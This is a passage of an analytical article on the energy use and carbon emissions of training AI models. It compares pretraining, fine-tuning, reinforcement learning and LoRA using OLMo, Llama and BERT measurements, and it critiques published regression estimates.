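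The unit in the printed average should most likely be 10^21 operations. The average would then be 140 grams per 10^18 operations, which is plausible but low, since the paper's assumptions imply 250 grams even for an H100 on an average grid. Google's paper contains a similar error. It multiplies GPT-3's compute by a newer chip's emissions rate and gets 83 million grams, but prints this as 83 million tonnes instead of 83 tonnes.

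Schneider and colleagues' measurements also suggest that some of Wang and colleagues' hardware assumptions are too optimistic. TPU v4 machines used 1.93 kWh per 10^18 operations, about twice what those assumptions imply. Part of the gap may come from idle time and work other than training, because Google's figure is an average over everything the machines did.

### Fine-tuned models

Wang and colleagues estimate that fine-tuned models emit about 1.6 times as much per operation as other models. The paper gives 0.14 for other models and 0.22 or 0.23, depending on the version of the paper, for fine-tuned ones. The ratio holds whatever the correct unit is. They attribute the difference to the smaller and less efficient computing clusters that people often use for fine-tuning.

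That may be true, but the compute regression would produce a gap even if efficiency were the same. With an elasticity of 0.83, emissions fall more slowly than compute, so the regression estimates higher emissions per operation for smaller jobs. If fine-tuned models used about a fourteenth of the compute of other models on the same chips and grid, the regression alone would make their estimated emissions per operation 1.6 times as high. Finding out how much of the gap is real would require data from models whose energy use was measured.

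Despite the higher rate, fine-tuned models account for only 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes of the total, again depending on the version, or about 5 to 7%. This is more because few models were classified as fine-tuned than because each one emitted little. Wang and colleagues' averages do not differ much, at 8 tonnes for a fine-tuned model and 12 tonnes for any other, and dividing the fine-tuned total by 8 suggests that they classified only about 400 to 500 models as fine-tuned. They instead attribute the small total to the enormous scale of pretraining.

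An average of 8 tonnes for fine-tuned models is surprisingly high, since fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter K2 emitted only 4.2 tonnes. Some entries may wrongly include the compute used to pretrain the base model. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* found this error among fine-tuned models in Epoch AI's database. Wang and colleagues also exclude vision and multimodal models whose developers trained only a small set of added parameters, because they consider the compute negligible. Excluding these low-compute runs raises the average.

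For language models, however, they probably underestimate the computation that this kind of fine-tuning needs. They count frozen parameters (those that training leaves unchanged) as needing 20 to 50% of the usual computation. The rule of six suggests about 67%, because freezing a parameter saves only two of the six operations, the ones that calculate how it should change.

Similar doubts apply to the 63% reduction for instruction-tuned models in the size regression. It implies that these models emit 37% as much as other models of the same size, whereas fine-tuning K2 emitted 2.5% as much as pretraining it. The gap could again arise because some entries include the base model's emissions. If roughly three-quarters of the instruction-tuned entries included them and the rest covered only fine-tuning, at K2's 2.5%, the coefficient would be about −1.0, which corresponds to a 63% reduction.

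## What changes when only model size or data changes

The regressions above compare models from many developers, whose chips, grids and accounting methods differ. Comparing models that one developer trained on similar hardware and measured in the same way removes most of those differences. The Allen Institute for AI has published enough about its OLMo language models to make this possible. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues reported energy and emissions for the final training runs of 13 models, 11 of which are in the table. The last column divides energy by the product of parameters (in billions) and tokens (in trillions), and would be constant if energy followed the rule of six exactly.

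| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | MWh per unit of parameters × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 20M | 0.02 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 24 |
| OLMo 60M | 0.06 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 12 |
| OLMo 150M | 0.15 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1 | 9.4 |
| OLMo 300M | 0.3 | 1.7 | 5 | 2 | 9.8 |
| OLMo 700M | 0.7 | 1.7 | 8 | 3 | 6.7 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 3 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| OLMo 7B, unreleased | 7 | 2 | 67 | 22 | 4.8 |
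| OLMo 7B, 2024 update | 7 | 3 | 95 | 32 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7 | 4 | 157 | 52 | 5.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13 | 5.6 | 288 | 101 | 4.0 |
| OLMoE (mixture-of-experts) | 1 active, 7 total | 5 | 54 | 18 | 11 (active) |

Two entries involve some inference. Morrison and colleagues write that their 7B models processed 2, 3 and 4 trillion tokens but specify the count only for OLMo 2 7B, so the table assigns the other two counts by energy use. They also list 230 MWh for the 13B model, although its emissions and water use both imply 288 MWh. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives 257 MWh for the GPUs alone. Multiplying this by the data centre's PUE of 1.12 gives 288 MWh, so the 230 MWh figure probably comes from dividing by PUE instead.

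The 13B model was trained mostly in Iowa and the others in Texas, but location hardly affects the comparison. Iowa's grid is slightly dirtier, but the Texas data center has a higher PUE, so a kilowatt-hour of GPU electricity emits about 0.40 kg in Texas and 0.39 kg in Iowa.

The table omits two early 7B models whose emissions show how much location could have mattered. One used 149 MWh on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs entirely on hydroelectric power, and Morrison and colleagues count the model's emissions as zero. The other used 114 MWh and emitted 70 tonnes, which implies a carbon intensity of 0.61 kg per kWh, nearly twice that of the Texas grid. Morrison and colleagues state that every model except the 13B ran in the same data centre, but that cannot be true of these two.

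### Size with the data held fixed

The five smallest models all processed 1.7 trillion tokens, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. The largest has 35 times as many parameters as the smallest but used only 10 times as much energy. A line fitted to the logarithms of size and energy for all five has a slope of about 0.68, so doubling the size goes with about 1.6 times the energy.

The formula predicts a doubling. Part of the gap likely arises because very small models have too little work per step to keep a chip busy, so more of the electricity goes on overheads. The stated sizes may also leave out the table that turns tokens into numbers.

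Across all ten dense models, energy rises by about 0.81% for each 1% increase in parameters × tokens. This elasticity is close to the 0.83 that Wang and colleagues found for emissions and compute, but it avoids the circularity in their estimate because the OLMo figures come from measured GPU power.

Parameter count multiplied by token count accounts for about 99% of the variation in log energy among these ten models, and parameter count alone accounts for about 97%. Parameter count alone accounts for so much partly because it varies 650-fold, while token count varies only about threefold and tends to rise with model size.

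### Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B

The next generation, Olmo 3, allows a comparison between larger models. Both sizes are dense and were trained on H100 GPUs in Texas. The energy figures come from Morrison and colleagues' 2026 study, which rounds the pretraining data to 6 trillion tokens for both. The models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), gives the exact counts.

| | 7B | 32B | Ratio |
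|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens (trillions) | 5.93 | 5.5 | 0.93 |
| Pretraining energy (MWh) | 304 | 1,423 | 4.7 |
| Energy for one midtraining run on 100 billion tokens (MWh) | 5.0 | 20.3 | 4.0 |
| Energy for the whole base model (MWh) | 315 | 1,515 | 4.8 |
| Emissions for the whole base model (tonnes) | 105 | 503 | 4.8 |

The 32B model has 4.6 times as many parameters and used 4.8 times as much energy. These ratios are close partly by coincidence, because several differences between the runs offset each other.

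The 32B model processed 7% fewer tokens in pretraining than the smaller model, which lowered its energy use. The developers then ran its midtraining, a shorter stage on selected high-quality data, twice and merged the results. It also processed twice as many tokens in the stage that teaches the model to handle long texts. Over all the stages in the base figure, including a first round of fine-tuning, parameters × tokens is about 4.4 times as high for the 32B model as for the smaller one.

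Interruptions raised the 32B model's energy use further. Ettinger and colleagues report a normal training speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU for this model. At that speed, pretraining would have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours, but it took 1.05 million, or 35% more. The same calculation for the 7B model gives an overrun of only 10%. The researchers mention crashes and other engineering problems during the 32B run.

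Midtraining offers a cleaner test, because each run covered 100 billion tokens and the 32B runs finished in close to the expected time. The 32B model used 4.0 times as much energy as the 7B model, an elasticity of about 0.9. The elasticity may be below 1 partly because the rule of six ignores the computation that relates tokens to each other. The reported speeds and chip utilisation imply that the 32B model needs only about 3.7 times as many operations per token, so this computation is probably a larger share of the total in the 7B model.

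Meta's Llama 2 gives a similar result. Meta trained the 7B and 13B versions on 2 trillion tokens each, and Morrison and colleagues' 2025 table lists their energy use as 81 and 162 MWh. The 13B figure is twice the 7B figure, for 1.9 times the parameters, although Meta based both on the chips' rated power rather than measurements.

Comparing Olmo 3 with OLMo 2 is harder, even at the same size and in the same data centre, because only the 2026 study includes a factor of 1.74 for the rest of the server. With that factor, Olmo 3 7B's pretraining appears to have used 1.9 times as much energy as OLMo 2 7B's training, for 1.5 times as many tokens. Without it, Olmo 3 7B used about 175 MWh, only 11% more. On that basis, energy per token fell by about a quarter, which fits the software improvements that Ettinger and colleagues describe.

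### Total parameters and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so it needs less computation than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active on any token. Training it on 5 trillion tokens used 54 MWh, while training the dense OLMo 2 7B on 4 trillion tokens used 157 MWh.

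If OLMoE used as much energy per parameter and token as OLMo 2 7B, training it would use 196 MWh based on its total parameter count, or 28 MWh based on its active parameter count. It actually used nearly twice the lower estimate. Most of that gap also appears in the dense 1B model, which used 10 MWh per trillion tokens, compared with OLMoE's 10.8. Morrison and colleagues suggest the remaining difference comes from the extra computation needed to route tokens to different parts of the network.

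Meta's Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, are a much larger example. They have the same number of active parameters, but Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters (Meta model card, 2025). Llama 3.1 405B, an earlier dense model, has about as many total parameters as Maverick.

| | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
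| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 17 | about 40 | 1,354 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 17 | about 22 | 645 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | about 15 | 8,930 |

Training Maverick emitted 48% as much carbon as training Scout, close to the 55% ratio of their token counts, even though Maverick has more total parameters. Maverick used about 13% fewer GPU-hours per token. One possible reason is that Scout can handle texts of up to 10 million tokens, compared with 1 million for Maverick, and training on long texts takes more computation per token. The token counts are also approximate.

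Training Llama 3.1 405B emitted 14 times as much carbon as training Maverick, even though Llama 3.1 405B has almost the same total number of parameters and processed fewer tokens. Active parameters multiplied by tokens is about 16 times as high for Llama 3.1 405B, which is a dense model, and this is enough to account for the difference.

These emissions figures are estimates based on GPU-hours, not measurements of electricity use. Meta assumes that every H100 draws its rated 700 watts, so Scout's 5.0 million GPU-hours and Maverick's 2.38 million both work out at 0.27 kg per GPU-hour. Comparing the two models' emissions therefore amounts to comparing their GPU-hours. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that scores AI developers on disclosure, quotes the same figures in its *Meta Transparency Report*. The report gives Meta credit for reporting emissions but not for reporting energy or compute,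 because the model card lists watts and hours instead of kilowatt-hours and operations.

Patterson and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2021. GShard, a mixture-of-experts translation model from Google with about 600 billion parameters, took about 55 times less energy to train than GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion. This is a weaker test than the Llama 4 comparison because the models differ in much more than architecture. GShard ran on Google's TPU v3 chips and GPT-3 on NVIDIA's less efficient V100s, which could account for roughly a factor of two. The models also learned different tasks from different amounts of data, and training can stop once a translation model translates well, whereas GPT-3 needed broader abilities. The comparison shows that a model with more than three times the parameters can take far less energy to train, but it doesn't isolate the saving from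 sparsity.

### The same model with more or less data

The three dense 7B models in the first table differ almost only in their training data. They used about 34, 32 and 39 MWh per trillion tokens, so total energy rose roughly in proportion to the amount of data. OLMo 2 7B, trained on 4 trillion tokens, used 65% more energy than the model trained on 3 trillion, for only a third more tokens, but it also has a newer design.

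Changes to a single run avoid that problem. Ettinger and colleagues first scheduled Olmo 3 7B to train on 5 trillion tokens, then extended the run to 5.93 trillion. At the run's average energy use, the extension added about 48 MWh and 16 tonnes of emissions. They stopped the 32B model at 5.5 trillion tokens instead of completing the same dataset, which saved about 111 MWh and 37 tonnes. Training on the last 7% of the data would have used more than a third as much energy as the entire 7B pretraining run.

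Data has also driven much of the increase in emissions between generations of similar-sized models. Training Llama 2 7B emitted 31 tonnes, while training Llama 3.1 8B emitted 420, 13.5 times as much. The newer model is only slightly larger, but Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. Together, the differences in size and data predict about 8.6 times the emissions. Changes in hardware and in Meta's accounting method could explain the rest.

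Experiments that deliberately reduce training data are less common, and few of them measure energy. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (Wilson, Millard and colleagues, 2026) looked at ten methods for selecting a smaller training set. Three of the ten papers on these methods gave energy efficiency as a motivation, but only one measured the energy saved.

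Wilson and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of 1.28 million labelled images. They used one A100 GPU, trained each classifier first with all the images and then with a random 25% removed, and measured the energy used in each pass over the data.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Full dataset (kWh per pass) | 25% removed (kWh per pass) | Energy saved | Time saved |
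|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 | 0.280 | 0.199 | 29% | 32% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 0.394 | 0.265 | 33% | 40% |
| Swin-T | 28.3 | 0.700 | 0.530 | 24% | 24% |

Removing a quarter of the images removes a quarter of the arithmetic, so Swin-T's 24% saving is close to the 25% expected from the formula. The ResNets saved more, which Wilson and colleagues take as evidence that dataset size, time and energy are not interchangeable. The extra saving probably comes from the machine rather than the model. Dividing energy by time gives an average power draw for ResNet-50 of about 580 watts on the full dataset and 650 watts on the smaller one. The GPU may have spent less time waiting for images, perhaps because more of the smaller dataset fitted in memory. On a machine that already loads images fast enough, the saving would be closer to 25%.

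The same results show that parameter counts predict energy use poorly across different designs. Swin-T has 30% more parameters than ResNet-34 but used 2.5 times as much energy per pass on the same images and GPU. Image models can apply the same parameters at many positions in an image, so two models with similar parameter counts can need very different amounts of computation. The rule of six works well for OLMo partly because its dense models all have similar designs.

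### What the smaller dataset costs in accuracy

Whether cutting data is useful depends on how well the resulting model works. For evidence on this, Wilson and colleagues rely on two earlier studies that chose which images to remove instead of removing them at random. A method called Dyn-Unc removed 25% of ImageNet-1K with no loss of accuracy for Swin-T. Another method, InfoMax, removed 30 or 35% (the paper gives both figures) with no loss for ResNet-34.

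The energy savings and the accuracy results therefore come from different subsets. Random removal requires no extra computation but lowers accuracy more than careful selection does. The energy table does not include the computation needed for careful selection. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that a method like Dyn-Unc can need as much computation as a full training run.

If selecting the data takes as much energy as a full training run, doing so for a single model would increase total energy use by about 70%, because the second run, on the selected subset, would still use roughly 70% as much energy as the first. The selection saves energy overall only after three or four runs on the same subset. That much reuse is realistic for a popular shared dataset, since Wilson and colleagues estimate that researchers trained models from scratch on ImageNet-1K about 46,000 times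 between 2017 and 2025. It is less realistic for a company's private data.

These findings may not apply to language models. Wilson and colleagues tested only image classifiers and warn that a subset good enough for classification can leave out rare cases that a generative model needs. Large datasets can also make models more reliable in unusual situations, which a single accuracy score may not reflect.

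### Tokens processed and stored data

Making fewer passes over the data also saves energy. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the standard ImageNet run with ResNet-50, which makes 300 passes over 130 GB of images, uses about 118 kWh. Stopping after 100 passes would reduce this to about 39 kWh, saving much more energy than removing a quarter of the images. The stored dataset would stay the same size, though accuracy might suffer. Storing a copy of ImageNet-1K for a year uses far less energy than the standard training run, about 8 kWh by the paper's figures.

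Language models raise the same problem. According to the Allen Institute's page *OLMo 2 32B*, the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models used the same pretraining dataset of 3.9 trillion tokens. Training covered the dataset once for the 7B model and 1.3 times for the 13B model. Researchers who recorded only dataset size would find no difference in data between the two models and would attribute all of the 13B model's extra energy use to its larger size.

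For Olmo 3, "the dataset" is ambiguous. Ettinger and colleagues released a pool of 9 trillion tokens, a mix of 5.93 trillion drawn from that pool for training, and a sample of 150 billion for researchers with less computing power. Someone filling in a dataset-size field could reasonably link to any of the three, and none matches the 5.5 trillion tokens that the 32B model processed in pretraining.

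Wilson and colleagues suggest that training on less data could work for the largest models, citing research showing that language models can perform competitively when developers repeat a limited amount of text. Repetition reduces the amount of text that developers have to collect and store, but it doesn't reduce training emissions, because the model still processes the same number of tokens.

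## How fine-tuning compares with pretraining when both are measured

By the emissions formula, fine-tuning should emit less than pretraining because it usually processes far fewer tokens. Wang, Na and colleagues (2023; not the Wang and colleagues behind *Hugging Carbon*) checked this in *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT* by running both on the same machines. They pretrained BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia and a collection of books, then fine-tuned it on eight datasets for four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions, judging sentiment and picking out names.

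One machine had four A100 GPUs and the other had four RTX 8000s. Pretraining used all four GPUs and fine-tuning used one, as is common. The researchers measured energy with CodeCarbon and checked some readings with a meter at the wall. The meter read about 6% higher on average, so they raised CodeCarbon's figures by that much.

On the RTX 8000 machine, pretraining took 357 hours and used 368 kWh. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures for text length and energy per example.

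| Dataset | Examples | Energy to fine-tune (kWh) | Fine-tuning runs that equal one pretraining run | Energy per million tokens (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 6,000 | 0.008 | 45,109 | 8.5 |
| CoNLL 2003 (names) | 21,000 | 0.021 | 17,886 | 9.2 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 70,000 | 0.081 | 4,540 | 10.0 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 50,000 | 0.151 | 2,441 | 9.5 |
| CoNLL 2012 (names) | 143,000 | 0.207 | 1,778 | 9.2 |
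| SQuAD v1 (questions) | 98,000 | 0.537 | 685 | 9.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions) | 142,000 | 0.795 | 463 | 9.0 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 433,000 | 0.938 | 392 | 8.9 |

Even the most demanding fine-tuning run used about 0.3% as much energy as pretraining. The 2023 Hugging Face study, which found no significant difference between the two, compared different models trained on different machines.

The number of examples in a dataset does not reliably predict fine-tuning energy. SQuAD v2 and CoNLL 2012 have almost the same number of examples, but fine-tuning on SQuAD v2 took nearly four times as much energy because its texts are much longer. Wang and colleagues found that running time and the number of tokens processed were the best predictors. The token count has to include padding, the filler tokens that bring every text in a batch up to the length of the longest. With padding included, energy per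 token differs by less than 20% between the eight datasets, while total energy differs more than a hundredfold.

Pretraining BERT used about as much energy per token as fine-tuning it. The first stage of pretraining, on short texts, used about 8 Wh per million tokens if each GPU processed the 64 texts per step that the paper lists. Nearly all of the difference in energy between pretraining and fine-tuning therefore comes from the amount of data.

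The A100 machine gave similar ratios, from about 400 to 58,000 fine-tuning runs per pretraining run. Its emissions figures are less reliable than its energy figures because most of the fine-tuning entries equal the energy multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity in pounds, although the table labels them as kilograms. Dividing pretraining emissions by these entries would give a ratio less than half the real one.

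### Olmo 3 stage by stage

BERT is tiny by current standards, and Wang and colleagues make no claims about much larger models. The best evidence on larger models comes from Morrison and colleagues' 2026 study of Olmo 3, which reports the energy used in every stage of training. Each size of Olmo 3 has two finished versions built from the same base model. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first.

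| Stage | 7B (kWh) | 32B (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 303,950 | 1,422,705 |
| Midtraining and long texts | 8,522 | 67,102 |
| Fine-tuning on worked-out reasoning | 2,894 | 24,864 |
| Shared base (total of the rows above) | 315,366 | 1,514,671 |
| Instruct post-training | 4,646 | 5,659 |
| Think post-training | 8,524 | 98,464 |

For the 32B models, Instruct post-training used 0.4% as much energy as training the base model, and Think post-training used 6.5%. For the 7B models, Instruct used 1.5% and Think used 2.7%.

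These percentages understate the energy used for fine-tuning, because the shared base already includes a fine-tuning stage. The developers trained the base on examples of worked-out reasoning before splitting it into Instruct and Think, because this also improved Instruct's maths and coding. If that stage counts as fine-tuning, fine-tuning used 2.0% as much energy as the earlier stages for the 32B Instruct model and 8.3% for the Think model.

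The type of training can affect emissions more than model size does. Pretraining the 7B model used 303,950 kWh, about 54 times the 5,659 kWh used for instruct post-training of the 32B model. Both ran in the same data centre, so their emissions differ by the same factor.

The gap is much smaller for reasoning models, and fine-tuning a large one can take as much electricity as pretraining a smaller model. All of the 32B Think model's fine-tuning, including the stage in the shared base, used about 123,000 kWh. Pretraining one of the early 7B OLMo models on about 2 trillion tokens used 67,000 kWh, or roughly 117,000 kWh with the 2026 study's allowance for the rest of the server.

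Model size still affects energy use within a single type of fine-tuning. Both sizes of Instruct trained on about 1.7 billion tokens of example answers, but the 32B model has 4.6 times as many parameters as the smaller one and used 4.5 times as much energy in this stage.

### Why reasoning took 17 times as much energy

Nearly all of the difference between Instruct and Think comes from reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes many answers to each problem, a program checks or scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Some of the GPUs generate answers while others update the model.

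| 32B post-training | Instruct (kWh) | Think (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 875 | – |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers | 441 | 499 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 3,575 | 85,817 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 768 | 12,148 |
| Total | 5,659 | 98,464 |

Generating answers accounts for 87% of the energy in Think post-training. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768, and the training ran for more steps than Instruct's. Reinforcement learning updated the 32B Think model on about 18.7 billion tokens, 33 times as many as for Instruct.

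Those 18.7 billion tokens are about 0.3% of the number in pretraining, but reinforcement learning used 6.9% as much energy as pretraining, or about 20 times as much per token. The rule of six cannot explain this difference. Training on a token takes six operations per parameter and generating it adds about two, which should raise the total by only a third.

The main reason is probably that a model generates its answers one token at a time, which uses much less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than processing a whole text at once. The GPUs that updated the model were also idle about three-quarters of the time, until answers arrived. Some of the generated answers may not have been used in training, in which case the actual number of tokens was higher than the count.

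The 17-fold gap at 32B does not hold for all reasoning models. At 7B, Think post-training used only 1.8 times as much energy as Instruct. Even at 32B, the gap falls to about fourfold if the shared reasoning stage is counted for both versions. The energy for generating answers is an estimate, because all four figures in the study work out at 600 watts per GPU. If some of those GPUs were often idle, the true figures are lower.

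### What LoRA saves

Many people fine-tune a model by training adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and leave the original model unchanged. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, to each weight matrix W in the model, and training adjusts only B and A.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) works out how much computation this saves. Freezing W saves a third of the operations, as the rule of six implies, but the added tables take some of that back. If W has N rows and N columns, and the thin tables have a width of R, called the rank, the ratio is

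LoRA ÷ full fine-tuning = 2/3 + 2R/N

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA takes 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. LoRA adds some operations in the forward pass, but the total falls as long as the software skips calculating gradients for the frozen weights. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) states instead that LoRA adds operations in training.

Measured savings are often smaller than a third. In *EURO-5K*, Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026) trained BERT models to find reporting obligations in EU law. Five training runs used 0.065 to 0.076 kWh in total with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The researchers explain that the adapters' extra calculations lengthened training, which cancelled out the saving. They consider lower memory use the main benefit of LoRA.

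*EfficientLLM* (2025) tested larger models on H200 GPUs. Its energy consumption figures are power in watts, so a fair comparison has to divide them by the number of training examples processed per second. Across four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, LoRA used between 8% less and 5% more energy per example than full fine-tuning. DoRA, a more elaborate adapter method, used about twice as much as full fine-tuning.

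These comparisons are rough because the full fine-tuning runs used smaller batches and moved some data to the processor's memory. The paper says those batches were half the size, but that does not match its figures for examples per second. If they were half the size, the time per step suggests that LoRA used about a quarter less energy than full fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 8B.

Other tests gave mixed results. *FedQuad* (2025) reports that LoRA cut the time per batch by 30% for RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on an A6000 GPU. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) found that LoRA could be slower than full fine-tuning on an A100 with small batches. *Energy and Memory-Efficient PEFT Optimization for On-device SLMs on Consumer Single-GPU* (Akhmetzhanov, 2026) found that full fine-tuning used the most energy of the methods compared on a consumer GPU, with no significant gain in performance.

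A saving on each pass can also disappear if LoRA needs more steps to learn the same thing. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a 600-million-parameter model needed 13% more steps with LoRA at rank 64 than with full fine-tuning, and 56% more at rank 8. LoRA used 85% and 95% as much computation as full fine-tuning, respectively, in one run each.

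Small batches waste energy because each training step has a fixed overhead. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) measured a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form, on an H200 GPU. Energy per step rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of operations, from a fixed overhead of about 2,176 units, apparently joules, by 4.5 units for every 10^12 operations. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the overhead would be half of the total at about 15,000 tokens per step. The overhead is one reason energy tends to fall more slowly than computation in small jobs.

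LoRA saves even less in reinforcement learning, because the model still has to generate all of its answers. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. But updating the model took only 12% of the post-training energy for Olmo 3 32B Think, so cutting that part by a third would save about 4%.

### A category that spans four orders of magnitude

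"Fine-tuning" now covers jobs with very little in common. The table compares several of them with the pretraining of the same model.

| Type of further training | Example | Share of the base model's training |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow task | BERT on RTE | 0.002% of energy |
| One narrow task, larger dataset | BERT on MNLI | 0.3% of energy |
| Instruction post-training | Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.4% of energy |
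| Reasoning post-training | Olmo 3 32B Think | 6.5% of energy |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% of compute |
| Continued pretraining | Apertus 1.5 | just over 20% of energy |

A single average for the emissions of fine-tuned models, or a single regression coefficient such as the −1.0 in *Hugging Carbon*, mostly reflects which fine-tuning jobs are in the sample.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, took about 6 × 10^23 operations, nearly twice as many as all of GPT-3's training. Its share of energy was probably higher than 20%, because generating answers uses more energy per operation than pretraining.

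Reinforcement learning took much less compute in other reasoning models from the same period. It used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining the base model for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% as much for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both were first trained on reasoning examples generated by other models, so part of the computation behind them went into those other models.

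Fine-tuning can emit a lot of carbon even when it accounts for only 1% of a very large total. Llama-Nemotron Ultra's reinforcement learning took 140,000 H100-hours. At the rate implied by Meta's figures for Llama 4, 0.27 kg of CO2e per GPU-hour, it would have emitted about 38 tonnes, more than Meta reported for pretraining Llama 2 7B.

In 2025, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, a figure that probably covers only the reinforcement learning stage. If such growth continued, reinforcement learning would reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026. It is uncertain whether this has happened, because developers of frontier models rarely publish how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

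Experiments with small models suggest why developers might want to use more compute for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. But in larger models, extra reinforcement learning did little to raise the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and more pretraining sometimes helped more.

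### When many people fine-tune the same model

Fine-tuning can use a lot of energy in total, because a developer pretrains a model once while thousands of people may fine-tune it. Wang and colleagues make this point about BERT, noting that fine-tuning it 392 times on datasets like MNLI would use as much energy as pretraining did.

For Olmo 3 32B, it would take about 268 rounds of Instruct post-training to use as much energy as training the shared base model, but only 15 rounds of Think post-training, which uses more energy per round.

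This objection concerns the total emissions from fine-tuning across all users, not the emissions of a single run. The total is hard to estimate. *Hugging Carbon* attributes only about 5 to 7% of its estimated emissions to fine-tuned models, but it covers popular public models and counts each once, so it omits companies' private fine-tuning and the several trials most users run before publishing a model.

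### Who should account for the base model's emissions

Another objection is that a fine-tuned model's emissions include those of its base model. There are at least three ways to account for the base model's emissions, and they give very different results for the two 32B versions of Olmo 3.

| Method | Instruct (tonnes) | Think (tonnes) | Sum (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the added emissions | 1.9 | 32.7 | 34.6 |
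| Add the whole base to each model | 504.7 | 535.6 | 1,040.3 |
| Split the base equally between the two | 253.3 | 284.1 | 537.4 |

The actual total for the base and both versions was 537.4 tonnes. Adding the base's full emissions to each version counts them twice, and the error grows with every new fine-tuned version. Dividing the base's emissions among the versions gives the correct total, but each share depends on how many models people eventually build on the base, so the developer would have to keep revising the published figures. If 1,000 models shared the base's emissions equally, each would take on about half a tonne.

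Added emissions are the right measure for deciding whether to fine-tune an existing model or train a new one, because the base model's emissions have already happened. The exception is if demand for fine-tuning encourages developers to train more base models. Added emissions are also the right measure for comparing types of training, because including the base model hides the difference. Think's emissions are 17 times Instruct's when only post-training is counted, but 6% higher when each includes the whole base model.

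The full total instead measures how much training a finished model depends on. Both figures are useful if developers label them, but developers often don't do so on model pages that repeat the base model's number.

Wang and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller model that learns to imitate BERT. This took another 188 kWh, about half as much as pretraining BERT. Fine-tuning DistilBERT then used about half as much energy as fine-tuning BERT. They write that the savings make up for the extra training after 86 runs on a dataset like MNLI, but their own figures give about 410, since each run saves 0.457 kWh (188 ÷ 0.457 ≈ 411). For a dataset as small as RTE, it takes nearly 50,000 runs.

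### Trial runs and generated data

Final runs use only a small part of the computing time needed to develop a fine-tuned model. Development, excluding final runs, used 82% of the GPU-hours for Olmo 3. The share was 68.5% for pretraining but more than 91% for every stage of post-training. A final fine-tuning run is short, and the researchers tried many datasets, scoring methods and settings before choosing which to use.

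Morrison and colleagues used another 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, to generate training data for the fine-tuning stages and to filter out problems that were too easy. They estimate that this emitted 675 tonnes, more than the final runs of all the Olmo 3 models combined. The estimate is approximate because it uses the Texas data centre's PUE and carbon intensity instead of Frontier's.

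The study does not divide development emissions by stage, but each stage's share can be roughly estimated by assuming that its GPUs emitted as much per hour in development as in the final runs. The resulting total is within 1% of the published one. In the table, post-training includes the reasoning stage in the shared base.

| What the total includes | Pretraining, midtraining and long texts (tonnes) | Post-training (tonnes) | Post-training as a share of the earlier stages |
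|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | 598 | 48 | 8% |
| Development as well | about 2,820 | about 600 | 21% |
| Development and generated data | about 2,820 | about 1,270 | 45% |

Fine-tuning still emits less than the earlier stages in every row, but the gap narrows from about twelvefold to just over twofold. These wider totals cover the work of inventing and building Olmo 3's post-training, so they are the right ones for judging a developer's whole project. They are much less useful for estimating the emissions of a user who applies a published method to an existing model, since that user can skip most of the experiments and may be able to reuse the data.

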